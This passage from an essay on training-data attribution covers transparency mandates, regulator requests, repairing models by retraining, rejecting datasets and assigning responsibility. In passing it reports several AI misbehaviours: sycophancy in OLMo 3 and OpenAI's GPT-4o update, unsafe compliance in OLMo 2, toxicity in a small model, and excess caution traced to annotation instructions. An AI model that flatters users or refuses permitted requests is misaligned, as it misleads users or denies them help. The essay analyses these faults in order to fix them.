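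California has required a high-level summary of training data since January 2026. Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, objects that a list of a dataset's contents does not show why its makers chose it. A list of sources also omits the annotators' instructions, the judges' rubrics and the weights of the reward signals, which would be the most informative documents for preference data.

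Regulators can see more than the public. The AI Office can demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. It sent its first formal requests for information in August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as the 24th, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as the 29th. Some of the requests concerned security, outside evaluations and monitoring. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries. Mondaq mentions no request about what caused a particular behaviour.

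### Repairing a model

Attribution methods are already good enough to help repair a model, because the developer can test the repair. The developer retrains the model with the suspected data removed or changed, then checks that the fault is rarer, that other abilities have survived and that a random change of the same size would not have worked as well. These checks can show that the repair worked without showing that the explanation behind it was right. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) make the same point about controlled comparisons of pretraining data in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*.

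Testing an attribution can show that it is poor and help correct it. Coalson and colleagues used influence scores to find the documents that made a small language model toxic. Dropping the top 10% of documents reduced toxicity by no more than 10%. Dropping half reduced it by 33% but noticeably damaged the model's language ability. They then found that common words and isolated odd tokens had distorted the scores. After correcting for this, they penalised small groups of tokens during training instead of deleting documents, and toxicity fell by a factor of 4 to 10.

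Retraining similarly confirmed that the fix for OLMo 2's unsafe compliance worked. It also showed that the same approach failed on OLMo 3's sycophancy, so a developer could have tried something else before release. Retraining can confirm a fix only for behaviour that the developer measures. OpenAI could withdraw its GPT-4o update without tracing the fault to a cause, but because it had no sycophancy test, it did not know before launch that the update needed repair.

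### Rejecting a dataset

A developer who rejects a dataset is predicting that it would make the next model worse. The best evidence is a comparison between models trained with and without the dataset, using the mixture the developer plans to use and more than one random seed. Evidence that the dataset harmed an earlier model is only a starting point. Matlin and colleagues note that the data that contributed most in the past need not be the most useful for later training. Likewise, removing a dataset that did harm before may not improve the next model, because another dataset in the new mixture may introduce the same fault or counteract it.

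Decisions that affect more people should also be based on broader evidence. A developer who mistakenly drops a dataset from one project can put it back. A public warning that a dataset makes models sycophantic affects people who use other base models and training methods, so it should be based on tests with several of each. There is some evidence of this kind for OLMo 3's delta-learning pairs, since adding them also made Tülu 3 more sycophantic.

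### Holding someone responsible

The case for using attribution to assign responsibility is strongest for whole sources with large effects. For example, OLMo 3's delta-learning pairs can clearly make a model sycophantic. But that doesn't mean the company that made the Qwen teachers did anything wrong, because AllenAI chose to pair them. ChatGPT's users also aren't at fault for clicking on responses they liked, because OpenAI turned the clicks into a reward, decided how much they counted and launched the model despite its testers' doubts. OpenAI accepted that it was responsible for interpreting user feedback correctly.

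It is hard to establish how much one source of preference data contributed to a deployed model's behaviour. Retraining shows only an average effect across new models, and when sources overlap, there is no single correct way to divide the effect among them. The developer also holds the data, chooses which tests to run and may prefer an explanation that blames someone else. A supplier it blames can't contest that explanation without the preference pairs, the code and a great deal of compute.

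Many questions of responsibility don't depend on attribution. Whether a developer tested for a known risk, what its testers told it and why it launched are matters of record, whichever source caused the fault. Independent annotators can check whether an annotation contractor did its job by relabelling a random sample under the same written instructions. If the contractor's labels don't follow the instructions, it is at fault even if the trained model behaves well, and retraining is needed only to estimate the damage. If the labels do follow them, as they did for the woman with the changing mole, whoever wrote the instructions is responsible for any excess caution.
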